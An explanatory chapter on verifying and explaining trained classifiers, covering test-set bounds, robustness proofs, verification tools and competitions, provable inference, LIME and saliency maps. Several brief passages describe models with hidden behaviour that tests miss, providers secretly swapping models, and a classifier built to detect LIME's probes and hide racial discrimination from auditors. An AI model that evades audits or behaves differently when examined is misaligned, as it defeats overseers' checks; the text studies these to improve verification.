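A specification for a network that sorts photos into "dog" and "not a dog" would have to state which combinations of pixel values show a dog, and nobody can write this down. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, points out that people cannot easily say what features an image must have to depict a cat, and that developers use machine learning because such patterns are so hard to put into words. If somebody had a precise definition of a dog photo that a computer could check quickly, they could run it as a program and would not need the classifier.

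The training labels do not fill this gap, because they give the right answers only for photos in the training set, and the developers want the network to label other photos. They could specify that the network should give the answer most people would give. This is a reasonable aim, but reasoning about the weights cannot establish what most people would say about a photo.

The network's steps also lack the kind of reasons that the proof needs. A weight may be 0.0371 because many small adjustments reduced the errors on the training cases. This explains the weight's value, but it does not supply a statement that should be true after the first layer and remain true after the second. An engineer cannot check a hidden unit separately either, because the unit has no specification of its own. A unit that responds to both dogs' noses and door handles may be faulty, or other units may compensate for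 it.

Not all learned models have these problems. We can completely verify the nine-number network that labels coloured boxes and cylinders by checking the table of all four objects, because we know which label each object should get. The networks that combine rearrangements of five objects also have an exact specification, and Wu and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy for nearly half of theirs. A learned model with a specification can be verified in principle, though perhaps only with great effort. The dog classifier has no specification, so its developers have to settle for something weaker than a proof of correctness.

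### What a test set can establish

One substitute is a statistical guarantee, based on the network's errors on a test set. Suppose the network gets 300 of 10,000 photos wrong, an error rate of 3%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far this figure is likely to be from the true error rate:

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test cases and ε is the margin of error. For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 cases this is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.014. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate lies within about 1.4 percentage points of 3%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

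The formula doesn't include the network's size or design, so the guarantee is as strong for a network with a billion weights as for one with nine. But it holds only if the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the future cases. For example, testing a classifier on photos from one camera doesn't guarantee how it will perform on photos from another.

The developers must also fix the network before they look at the test results. If they compare 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and choose the best one, the inequality has to hold for all 1,000 at once. The margin then grows to √(ln 40,000 / 20,000), or about 2.3 points.

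An error rate is an average, so the network might be nearly perfect on most breeds and fail badly on one. If only 100 of the test photos show that breed, the margin of error for it is about 13.6 percentage points. Detecting rare failures takes even larger tests. When a network makes no mistakes on n independent cases, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes roughly three million cases without a mistake.

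ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had passed every test, its error rate in such encounters could still have been two per million. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) judged in *Reluplex* that such testing was insufficient for a version that used neural networks, because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and may fail on inputs between the tested ones.

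### Properties that people can specify

Katz and colleagues instead tried to prove particular properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers had built these 45 small networks to replace a table of more than two gigabytes in which the original system looked up its advice. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Some properties can be stated without a complete definition of good advice. For example, a network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved this property for the 42 networks to which they applied it. Another property was false. They found an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table, and planned to have the network retrained.

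With photos, the most widely studied partial property is *robustness*, meaning that small changes to an input do not change its label. Katz and colleagues define it as follows. A network is *δ-locally robust* at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ such that

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The expression on the left is the largest difference between x and x′ in any single feature. For a photo, the condition lets every pixel change, but none by more than δ. The definition assumes only that a barely visible change in brightness does not turn a dog into something else. This is much safer than trying to specify what a dog looks like, which the definition does not require.

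Robustness is much weaker than correctness. A classifier that labels everything "dog" is robust at every input, and one that labels a photo of a wolf "dog" may be robust at that photo too. A robustness proof therefore justifies believing that similar photos would get the same label, but not that the label is correct.

Robustness everywhere would not be desirable either. If the inputs form a continuous range, any classifier that uses two labels must switch from one to the other somewhere, and near that boundary a tiny change in the input can alter the label. Sometimes the label should change, as when the bank's rule accepts an applicant who asks for exactly three times their yearly income and refuses one who asks for a euro more. So the engineer has to decide, as part of the specification, for which inputs and for how large a δ the label should stay the same.

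### Splitting a network into cases

Even a tiny neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs, so a tool cannot try them all. But it can use the fact that a ReLU, max(0, z), is *active* when z is positive and *inactive* otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the rest of the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers.

The nine-number network shows how this works. Let colour and shape take any value from 0 to 1, so that an object can be partly red, and let the network assign the label 1 if y is at least 0.5. With s for the sum x1 + x2, its formulas are:

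h1 = max(0, s)

h2 = max(0, s − 1)

y = 1 − h1 + 2·h2

The red box has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which gives y = 0 and the label 0. To check whether the network is robust there for δ = 0.4, we have to consider every x1 from 0.6 to 1 and every x2 from 0 to 0.4. The sum s then lies between 0.6 and 1.4.

A quick method is to calculate bounds for one quantity after another. h1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and h2 between 0 and 0.4, so y is at least 1 − 1.4 + 0 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.2. The method therefore fails to rule out a y above 0.5. Its upper bound is too high because it combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which never occur together.

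The tool therefore splits the problem. Since s is at least 0.6, h1 is always active and needs no split. That leaves h2:

- **h2 is inactive (s is at most 1).** Then y = 1 − s, which lies between 0 and 0.4.
- **h2 is active (s is at least 1).** Then y = 1 − s + 2(s − 1) = s − 1, which also lies between 0 and 0.4.

In both cases y stays below 0.5, so the network is robust at the red box for δ = 0.4. It is not robust for δ = 0.6, because x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0 give y = 0.6 and the label 1.

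With n undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ⁿ cases to check. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of the splits. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily lets a ReLU have the wrong output and then repairs it, splitting the ReLU into two cases only after five attempts at repair. It also tightens its bounds as it runs. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

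One property checked with Reluplex limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex timed out on the other four.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that, in general, deciding whether some input satisfies one list of linear conditions while the network's output satisfies another is an NP-complete problem. Searching for a counterexample is a problem of this form, in which the second list describes the forbidden outputs.

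To show that the problem is this hard, Katz and colleagues built networks that encode logical puzzles. In a puzzle of the type *3-SAT*, one has to make a list of conditions true, each of the form "A or B or not C", by choosing which letters are true and which are false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test a condition:

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. Another unit adds up the results, and the total equals the number of conditions only if the choice of letters satisfies all of them. A method that could quickly verify any network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

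Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found two gaps in Katz and colleagues' proof, though they did not doubt the result. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof needs a way to prevent the network from accepting 0.5 as a value for "A is true". Katz and colleagues had added units meant to admit only values close to 0 or 1, but these units also admitted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with units that compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

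The other gap was in the argument that a computer can quickly confirm a "yes". Katz and colleagues used a suitable input as the solution to be checked, but they had not shown that such an input can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of the active ReLUs, which leaves only linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In their proof, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but is otherwise NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem remains in NP for any piecewise linear activation function.

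These results, like those on how much computation explanations require, concern the hardest networks of each size. Experiments are needed to determine how hard ordinary trained networks are to verify.

### What current tools can prove

Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the task if it proves the property or finds a counterexample.

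Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or about 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. Like most of the leading tools, it calculates bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor and splits cases only where the bounds are too wide. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 tasks. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The number of tools grew from the seven that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* to 13 a year later.

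The solved rates vary a great deal between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Parameters per network | Number of tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Photos, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Photos, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Photos, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
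| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Photos, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The sentence tasks make up almost a third of the main track, and without them the winner's overall rate would be about 91%. The rates also depend on how researchers selected the tasks. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100 tasks and left out photos on which a simple method already succeeds, so 80% is not the share of all photos that the tool could handle.

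Size does not predict difficulty well. The tool solved every task for a network with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of the tasks for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the tasks for the large network allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers contain more complicated nonlinear functions than ReLUs, and the researchers who proposed their tasks had removed the easy ones. The traffic-sign networks use almost only the weights 1 and −1, but no tool proved any of their properties, and the winner found 36 counterexamples.

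A reported solution can also be wrong. Verification tools are large programs with bugs, and the organisers recorded wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. The organisers can easily detect a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof can be detected only if somebody finds a real counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, far more than any other tool, and received full marks. Those proofs may all be correct, but the researchers who proposed the tasks warn that the results are weak evidence about false proofs, because nearly all the photos with known counterexamples had been removed.

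To catch such errors, the organisers include some tasks whose answers they already know. One set encodes 100 logical puzzles as networks, using the method from the NP-completeness proof, and three tools lost points on it for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples. The organisers eventually want each tool to supply a proof that another program can check. For now, an engineer who learns that her network is robust usually has to trust a computation that she cannot follow any better than the network itself.

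Rounding also makes verification harder. Many tools model the network with exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds. When an output lies very close to the boundary between two labels, the order in which the computer adds the numbers can change the label. The organisers settle such cases by running every counterexample with the same version of the same software. This makes the verdicts repeatable but does not show how the network would behave on another machine.

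### What makes a network easier to verify

In the worked example, the ReLU h1 was active throughout the neighbourhood, so it caused no split. The more of a network's ReLUs are *stable* in this sense, the easier verification is. A smaller neighbourhood makes more of them stable. At one of the inputs Katz and colleagues examined, Reluplex took more than four hours to prove robustness for δ = 0.1 but only six seconds for δ = 0.01. Verification is also easier when a network has few inputs, because a tool can then divide the range of inputs into small pieces and check each piece separately.

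Stability depends on how somebody has written the function down, as well as on the function itself. In the small network, s is never negative, so h1 always equals s. We could replace it with

1 + max(0, s − 1) − max(0, 1 − s)

which also equals s for every input. The network would compute exactly the same function as before, but each of the new ReLUs switches at s = 1, so neither is stable near the red box. A program called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify by changing them in a similar way. In the competition, the two best tools solved all 120 tasks that used this program or the original networks, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 78%. Two networks can thus give the same label to every input and still differ in how hard they are to verify, as the decision tree and the nine-number network differ in how hard they are to read.

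Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. In *certified training*, the learning algorithm calculates bounds on the outputs for a neighbourhood of each training photo and adjusts the weights so that even the worst value within the bounds gives the right label. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six such networks and tried to verify each on 10,000 test photos, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photo. Four of the networks classify small photos from the CIFAR-10 collection. Brightness has 256 levels, so a δ of 2/255 means that each colour value may change by up to two levels.

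| Network | δ | Correct on unchanged photos | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At the smaller δ, the wider network is slightly more accurate but much harder to verify. At the larger δ, width barely affects how often the tool runs out of time. But the developers accepted many ordinary mistakes in exchange for a guarantee against small changes. The networks trained for this δ misclassify more than two in five CIFAR-10 photos, whereas networks trained only for accuracy can misclassify fewer than one in twenty.

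Certified training widens the safe distance between an input and the nearest change of label, but it does nothing to make hidden units represent things people recognise. It can therefore make a network easier to verify without making it easier for a person to understand, whereas Euclid's algorithm is both verifiable and transparent.

### Checking a model with the developer's help

The company that trained a model often knows much more about it than the customer who wants to verify it. The customer could ask for evidence, but may have no reason to trust the company. Thorough testing does not always solve this problem, because theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find.

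In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* of a claim. The verifier does not trust the prover, so it asks for evidence that a dishonest prover would almost certainly be unable to supply. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues applied this idea to machine learning. They looked for ways a verifier could check whether a model is nearly as accurate as the best model of the same type, using less data than it would take to learn such a model.

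A simple case shows why this can be possible. Suppose a company sells a bank a rule that accepts everyone who earns at least 30,000. It admits that the rule is wrong for 20% of past applicants, but claims that no other cut-off would do much better. As evidence, the company states two figures:

- 10% of all applicants earned less than 30,000 and repaid their loans.
- 10% of all applicants earned at least 30,000 and failed to repay.

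A higher cut-off would still wrongly refuse all the low earners who repaid, and a lower one would still wrongly accept all the high earners who did not repay. Every possible cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 10% of the applicants, so the company's rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best one. The bank can check this without searching for a better cut-off. It only has to estimate two percentages from its own records, and it will find out if the company has invented them.

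Verifying a model with a single cut-off takes only a little less data than learning one, because a good cut-off is easy to learn. The difference is large for models that combine many cut-offs, because the data needed for learning grows in proportion to the number of cut-offs, while the data needed for verification grows roughly with the square root of that number. For another type of model, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the verifier needs only randomly chosen cases, even though the prover has to ask for the labels of particular ones. But they also found a type for which verification takes nearly as much data as learning.

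All these models are far simpler than a deep network that recognises dogs. The protocols also compare a model with others of its type and assume that the labels in the data are correct. If no cut-off predicts repayment well, the bank will learn that its rule is close to the best available, but the rule will still predict poorly. The protocols also do not show that the company later uses the model it sold, which requires a different kind of proof.

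### Checking one output

Someone who receives a single answer may not need to verify the program that produced it. Suppose an unknown program reports that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6. The recipient can easily confirm that 6 divides both numbers. The equation 6 = 3 × 18 − 48 shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides 18 and 48 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 6. An extended version of Euclid's algorithm supplies such an equation with every answer. The recipient can then check the answer in a minute, even if the program has many bugs that don't affect this result.

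A classifier's label comes without an equation of this kind, but there may be another way to check it. Robbins divides the outputs of AI systems into those that people can verify independently and those that they cannot. Anyone can look at a photo and see whether it contains a cat. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is. Robbins also counts a move in a game as verifiable, because it contributes to a clear win or loss. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first thought strange or simply bad, and the rest of the game showed how good it was. (A win is weaker evidence than a biopsy, since a player can make a bad move and win anyway.)

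Some labels are much harder to check independently than others. Anyone can check the label on a cat photo in a second, but checking a mole classifier's label takes a biopsy. If doctors did a biopsy on every mole, they would no longer need the classifier, so they want to rely on most of its labels unchecked. They can establish its record by checking a sample of the labels and using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error. Under Durán's computational reliabilism, an output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. The central question for this view is whether a good record entitles the doctors to rely on the labels they haven't checked.

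The sample used to check a classifier has to be random, but in practice it often isn't. If doctors biopsy only the moles that the program labels cancerous, they find out how many of those labels are wrong, but not how many cancers the program misses. A bank that uses a classifier to decide on loans has a worse version of this problem. It sees whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans. Although the label "will not repay" is precise, the bank can't check it for the applicants it refused, because they never got a loan.

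Some labels are impossible to check, even with unlimited access to the facts. Robbins's example is a program that selects the best candidate for a job. Even if the person it chooses does well, a rejected candidate might have done better, and members of a hiring committee can reasonably disagree about what "best" means. The employer could replace "best" with something measurable, such as staying for two years and meeting the sales targets, and then calculate the program's error rate on past employees. But a program with a very low error rate on that measure could still recommend people whom the committee would have good reason not to hire.

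## What can still be inspected in a trained classifier?

When nobody can check an output independently, people have to look for faults in the program that produced it. According to Creel, software at the Large Hadron Collider keeps only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and some physicists are considering deep learning for this job. Nobody could recover a collision that a network wrongly discarded. But the physicists could examine the network, and anyone with its files could look up nearly everything about it.

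### What full access provides

An engineer can print out every step of a network's calculation. Søgaard contrasts this with an imaginary doctor, Mary, who happens to have seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses it in another such patient, no health authority can establish whether the eyebrows influenced her, and she may not know herself. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist Bau says that neuroscientists may need five years to examine a handful of neurons, while he and his colleagues can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes.

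An engineer with full access can inspect seven things. One is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature or a weight changes very slightly.

| What the engineer has | What it justifies her in believing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The learning code | How training adjusts the parameters in general | What this training run produced |
| The architecture | Which functions the model could compute | Which of them it computes |
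| The exact weights | What label any given input gets, once she runs the model | What the inputs with the same label have in common |
| Every intermediate value for one input | How this label came about, step by step | What the values represent |
| Gradients | How the output responds to tiny changes | How it responds to larger ones |
| The effect of changing an input | Whether this change alters the label | Whether the same change would matter for other inputs |
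| The effect of changing an internal unit | Whether the unit contributes to this label | What the unit stands for |

The architecture of the nine-number network for coloured objects determines little about how the network labels them. If the 2 in y = 1 − h1 + 2·h2 were a 0, the network would have the same architecture but give the label 1 only to blue boxes.

Changing a unit's value provides better evidence than reading it, because it identifies a cause. For the red box, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 0. If the engineer sets h1 to 0 and leaves everything else alone, y rises to 1 and the label changes, so the red box gets its label because of h1. But this method can put a network into states that never occur otherwise. If she sets h1 to 0 for the red cylinder, h2 stays at 1 and y becomes 3. None of the four objects produces that combination of h1 and h2, so it is hard to say what the result implies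 about how the network treats real objects.

Bau distinguishes two easily confused questions about a network's internal activity: what information it contains, and what information the network uses. Researchers often look for information with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the units' values fitted to predict some property. If the small network had a third hidden unit, h3 = x1, with a weight of 0 in the formula for y, a probe could predict the object's colour from h3 without error. But the network would not use h3, and the engineer could confirm this by changing h3 and seeing that y stays the same.

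### When the training record is missing

An engineer may have a model's weights but not its training data, or may have both but not the order in which the learning algorithm processed the data. The missing information doesn't limit what she can learn about how the model labels inputs, because the weights determine every label. Without the training data, though, she can't look for wrong labels among the training cases or retrain the model with a suspicious case removed. She also can't check whether some of the test cases were in the training set, which would make the measured error rate too low.

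The order in which a classifier saw its training cases can sometimes be recovered from its weights. The perceptron that learned from the cases (1, 2) and (2, 1) ended up with weights equal to whichever case came first, so anyone who sees the weights 1 and 2 can infer that (1, 2) came first. Nobody knows how to do this with ten million cases and a million weights. Retraining in another order may produce a different model, whose history would not explain the original.

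Knowing the order of the training data is not enough without the random starting values. Søgaard points out that two networks with different starting values, trained on the same data in the same order, respond to different cases, because the effect of a case depends on the state of the network when the case arrives. Instead of a complete history, he suggests learning to predict the final model from a few dozen characteristics of the training set. This would greatly reduce the information an explanation has to cover, but it would skip all the steps between the training set and the final model.

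### What queries leave out

Many people can only send inputs to a classifier and read its answers. Páez (2025) observes in *Explainability of Algorithms* that companies sometimes hide the rest to protect their property.

Someone who can send queries to a classifier can still estimate its error rate or change one feature at a time to see how the output changes, but can rarely try every input. If the classifier returns numerical scores along with its labels, they can also estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn, though this takes about a million queries for a photo with a million pixel values.

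The customer cannot see or change the intermediate values, and so cannot tell whether the decision tree or the nine-number network produced the labels for the four objects. Creel notes that, on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining a system requires identifying its parts and how they interact, so its inputs and outputs alone are not enough.

Customers also cannot be sure that the same model answers every query. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a provider could secretly save money by switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights with less precision, skipping some layers or returning an old answer to a similar question. If the provider does this only occasionally, customers can't detect it from the answers.

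### Proofs that a committed model produced an output

Cryptographers can solve this last problem. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the weights. In practice, the provider cannot find other weights that produce the same code. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that weights matching the commitment produce that output from the given input. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

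Checking such a proof can take much less work than running the model again. Running a network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. To check a claimed product C = A·B, a verifier can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A·(B·r) with C·r. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the comparison takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. After 20 comparisons with fresh random lists, a wrong C has less than one chance in a million of going unnoticed. Current proof systems use more elaborate random checks, and many keep the matrices hidden.

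Most of the recent systems are for language models, which are very large classifiers whose labels are *tokens*, the word fragments that may come next in a text. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, developed with researchers from several other institutions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. On one H100 graphics processor, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Producing proofs takes about 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the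 model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

FlashProve's proofs concern a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and never chooses its next token at random. The model customers use normally differs in both respects, so its answer may differ from the one in the proof. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that specifies every rounding step exactly but does not hide the weights. Song's system checks a random sample of the rounded calculations that the provider actually carries out. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending a question to a cheaper model. Lowering the threshold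 from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much computation for proofs.

| System | Model | Time to prove | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | The whole run, with approximations |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens | The whole run of a whole-number version |
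| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens | The whole run, with exact rounding |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | 153 random samples of a run |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different statements, so the times are only roughly comparable. The figure for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a method that needs much less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only those along a few random paths from the output back to the input. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes about six milliseconds. This method provides less certainty because it assumes that different models produce clearly different intermediate values.

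All these methods verify the run without showing the function. Suppose the owner of the nine-number network attached a proof to every label. If a cosmic ray turned the 2 into a 0 during a run, no valid proof could connect the resulting label for a red cylinder to the committed weights. But if somebody had typed the 0 before the owner committed to the weights, every proof would be valid. A customer who receives a label with a proof knows that this fixed network produced it, which is part of what run transparency requires. She no longer has to trust the provider for that, but in Liu and Lorini's logic she can still rule out only the functions that give the input a different label, as she could after querying a provider she trusts.

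### Proofs about training

A provider could in principle also prove that it trained a model as stated, on a committed data set with a published learning algorithm. This takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover every update. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, observe that governments increasingly classify models by the computing used to train them, but rely on developers' own figures because no technical means of verifying training exists.

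Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something else. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts.
4. The developer proves what score the committed model gets on them.

Because the developer commits first, it cannot adapt the model to the test. For texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the result in less than half a second.

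Such a proof shows how well a model performs but not how it was developed, so a developer could pass with a model copied from someone else. The auditor can still find some evidence about the training data. If a model predicts a particular text unusually well, the developer may have trained it on that text.

### Short accounts and faithful ones

An engineer with full access does not need a proof that the run took place. She needs a shorter description of what the network computes than the list of its weights. Søgaard compares this task to summarising a book. A half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a full page does, and summaries that move further from the original wording tend to contain more statements that the original does not support. He proposes choosing the account of a network that minimises a weighted sum, which one can write as

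(disagreement with the network) + λ × (length of the account)

The number λ is the price of length. Here are three accounts of the small network, with length measured by the number of object types that an account has to mention:

| Account | Length | Share of objects it gets wrong | Sum for λ = 0.1 | Sum for λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything gets 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only blue boxes get 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
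| Only blue boxes and red cylinders get 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The complete rule is the best account under the lower penalty on length, but under the higher penalty the best account is the one that is wrong about half the objects. Søgaard hopes that learning theory can help quantify this trade-off, but the theory cannot determine which penalty an engineer should choose, because that depends on how much she can read and how much damage an error would do.

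The formula also does not specify what counts as disagreement. If only a difference in labels counts, the decision tree is a perfect account of the nine-number network, even though the two calculate those labels differently. An account that gets the labels right is enough for an applicant who wants to know which change would get her a loan, but an engineer who wants to predict the effect of modifying the network needs one that gets its parts right.

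### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is a method for explaining one label at a time. It looks for a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that imitates the classifier near a particular input. Since it needs only the classifier's outputs, it also works with query access. For the red box, it would go like this:

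1. **Make variants of the input.** Let u be 1 if a variant has a different colour and v be 1 if it has a different shape. The variants are the blue box, the red cylinder and the blue cylinder.
2. **Run the classifier on them.** The red box gets 0, the blue box 1, the red cylinder 1 and the blue cylinder 0.
3. **Weight each one by its closeness to the input.** The red box itself might count fully, the objects with one change half, and the blue cylinder a quarter.
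4. **Fit the simple model.** LIME chooses a, b and c in the formula g = a + b·u + c·v so that the weighted sum of the squared differences between g and the classifier's output is as small as possible.

For these numbers the solution is a = 2/9 and b = c = 1/3.

| Object | Classifier's label | g |
|---|---|---|
| Red box | 0 | 0.22 |
| Blue box | 1 | 0.56 |
| Red cylinder | 1 | 0.56 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 0.89 |

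With a cut-off of 0.5, the simple model correctly classifies the red box and the two objects that differ from it in only colour or shape. It misclassifies the blue cylinder because a weighted sum cannot represent two changes that cancel out. The result depends heavily on the weighting. If all four objects counted equally, the best fit would be g = 0.5 for every object, and a reader would conclude that neither colour nor shape matters.

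Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew. They trained two types of transparent model to recognise positive reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to ten words. They then had LIME pick ten words for each review in the test set. On average, it found more than 90% of the words the models had used. This is a good result, but the test checks only whether LIME finds the relevant features, which it also does for the red box, and not whether it gets their combined effect right.

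LIME's reliance on artificial variants of an input is another weakness. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real people by their race but used a harmless feature whenever an input looked like one of those variants. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless feature. An auditor who has only query access and relies on LIME could therefore approve a classifier that discriminates.

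### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input that influenced the output most. The simplest version uses the gradient with respect to each pixel, so it requires access to the weights. Søgaard describes such maps as very small linear models, with one feature for each part of the input.

In the small network, the gradient depends on the sum s = x1 + x2. If s is between 0 and 1, then y = 1 − s, and the gradient is −1 for both features. If s is greater than 1, then y = s − 1, and the gradient is +1 for both. The red box lies on the boundary, at s = 1. Common software treats the slope of max(0, z) at z = 0 as 0, so it would report −1 for both features of the red box. From this gradient, an engineer would expect y to fall if the box became a cylinder, but y rises from 0 to 1. For the blue box, the same software reports 0 for both features, although changing either one changes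 the label.

These errors arise because a gradient describes only tiny changes. In large networks, researchers use various averages and corrections to reduce the errors. They can test the resulting maps by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. A map that looks much the same afterwards cannot depend on what the network has learned. In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied this test to eight saliency methods on networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. Five of the eight failed on images of collapsed lungs, and two on images of pneumonia.

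Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with areas that radiologists had marked. For collapsed lungs, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, while a network trained to outline the affected area scored 0.404. This shows that doctors shouldn't use the maps to locate disease. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful to the classifier, because the classifier may have relied on something outside the marked area, which a faithful map would highlight.

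### Tracing a label to training cases

An explanation can refer to training cases instead of parts of the input. *Training-data attribution* estimates how an output would have changed if a particular case had not been in the training set. For a Naive Bayes classifier, one can subtract the case from the counts. For a network, the direct method is to train it again without the case, so doing this for each of ten million cases would require ten million training runs.

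In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed an approximation called an influence function. If a training set has n cases, removing one of them changes the network's loss on a test input by roughly

(1/n) · gᵀ H⁻¹ k

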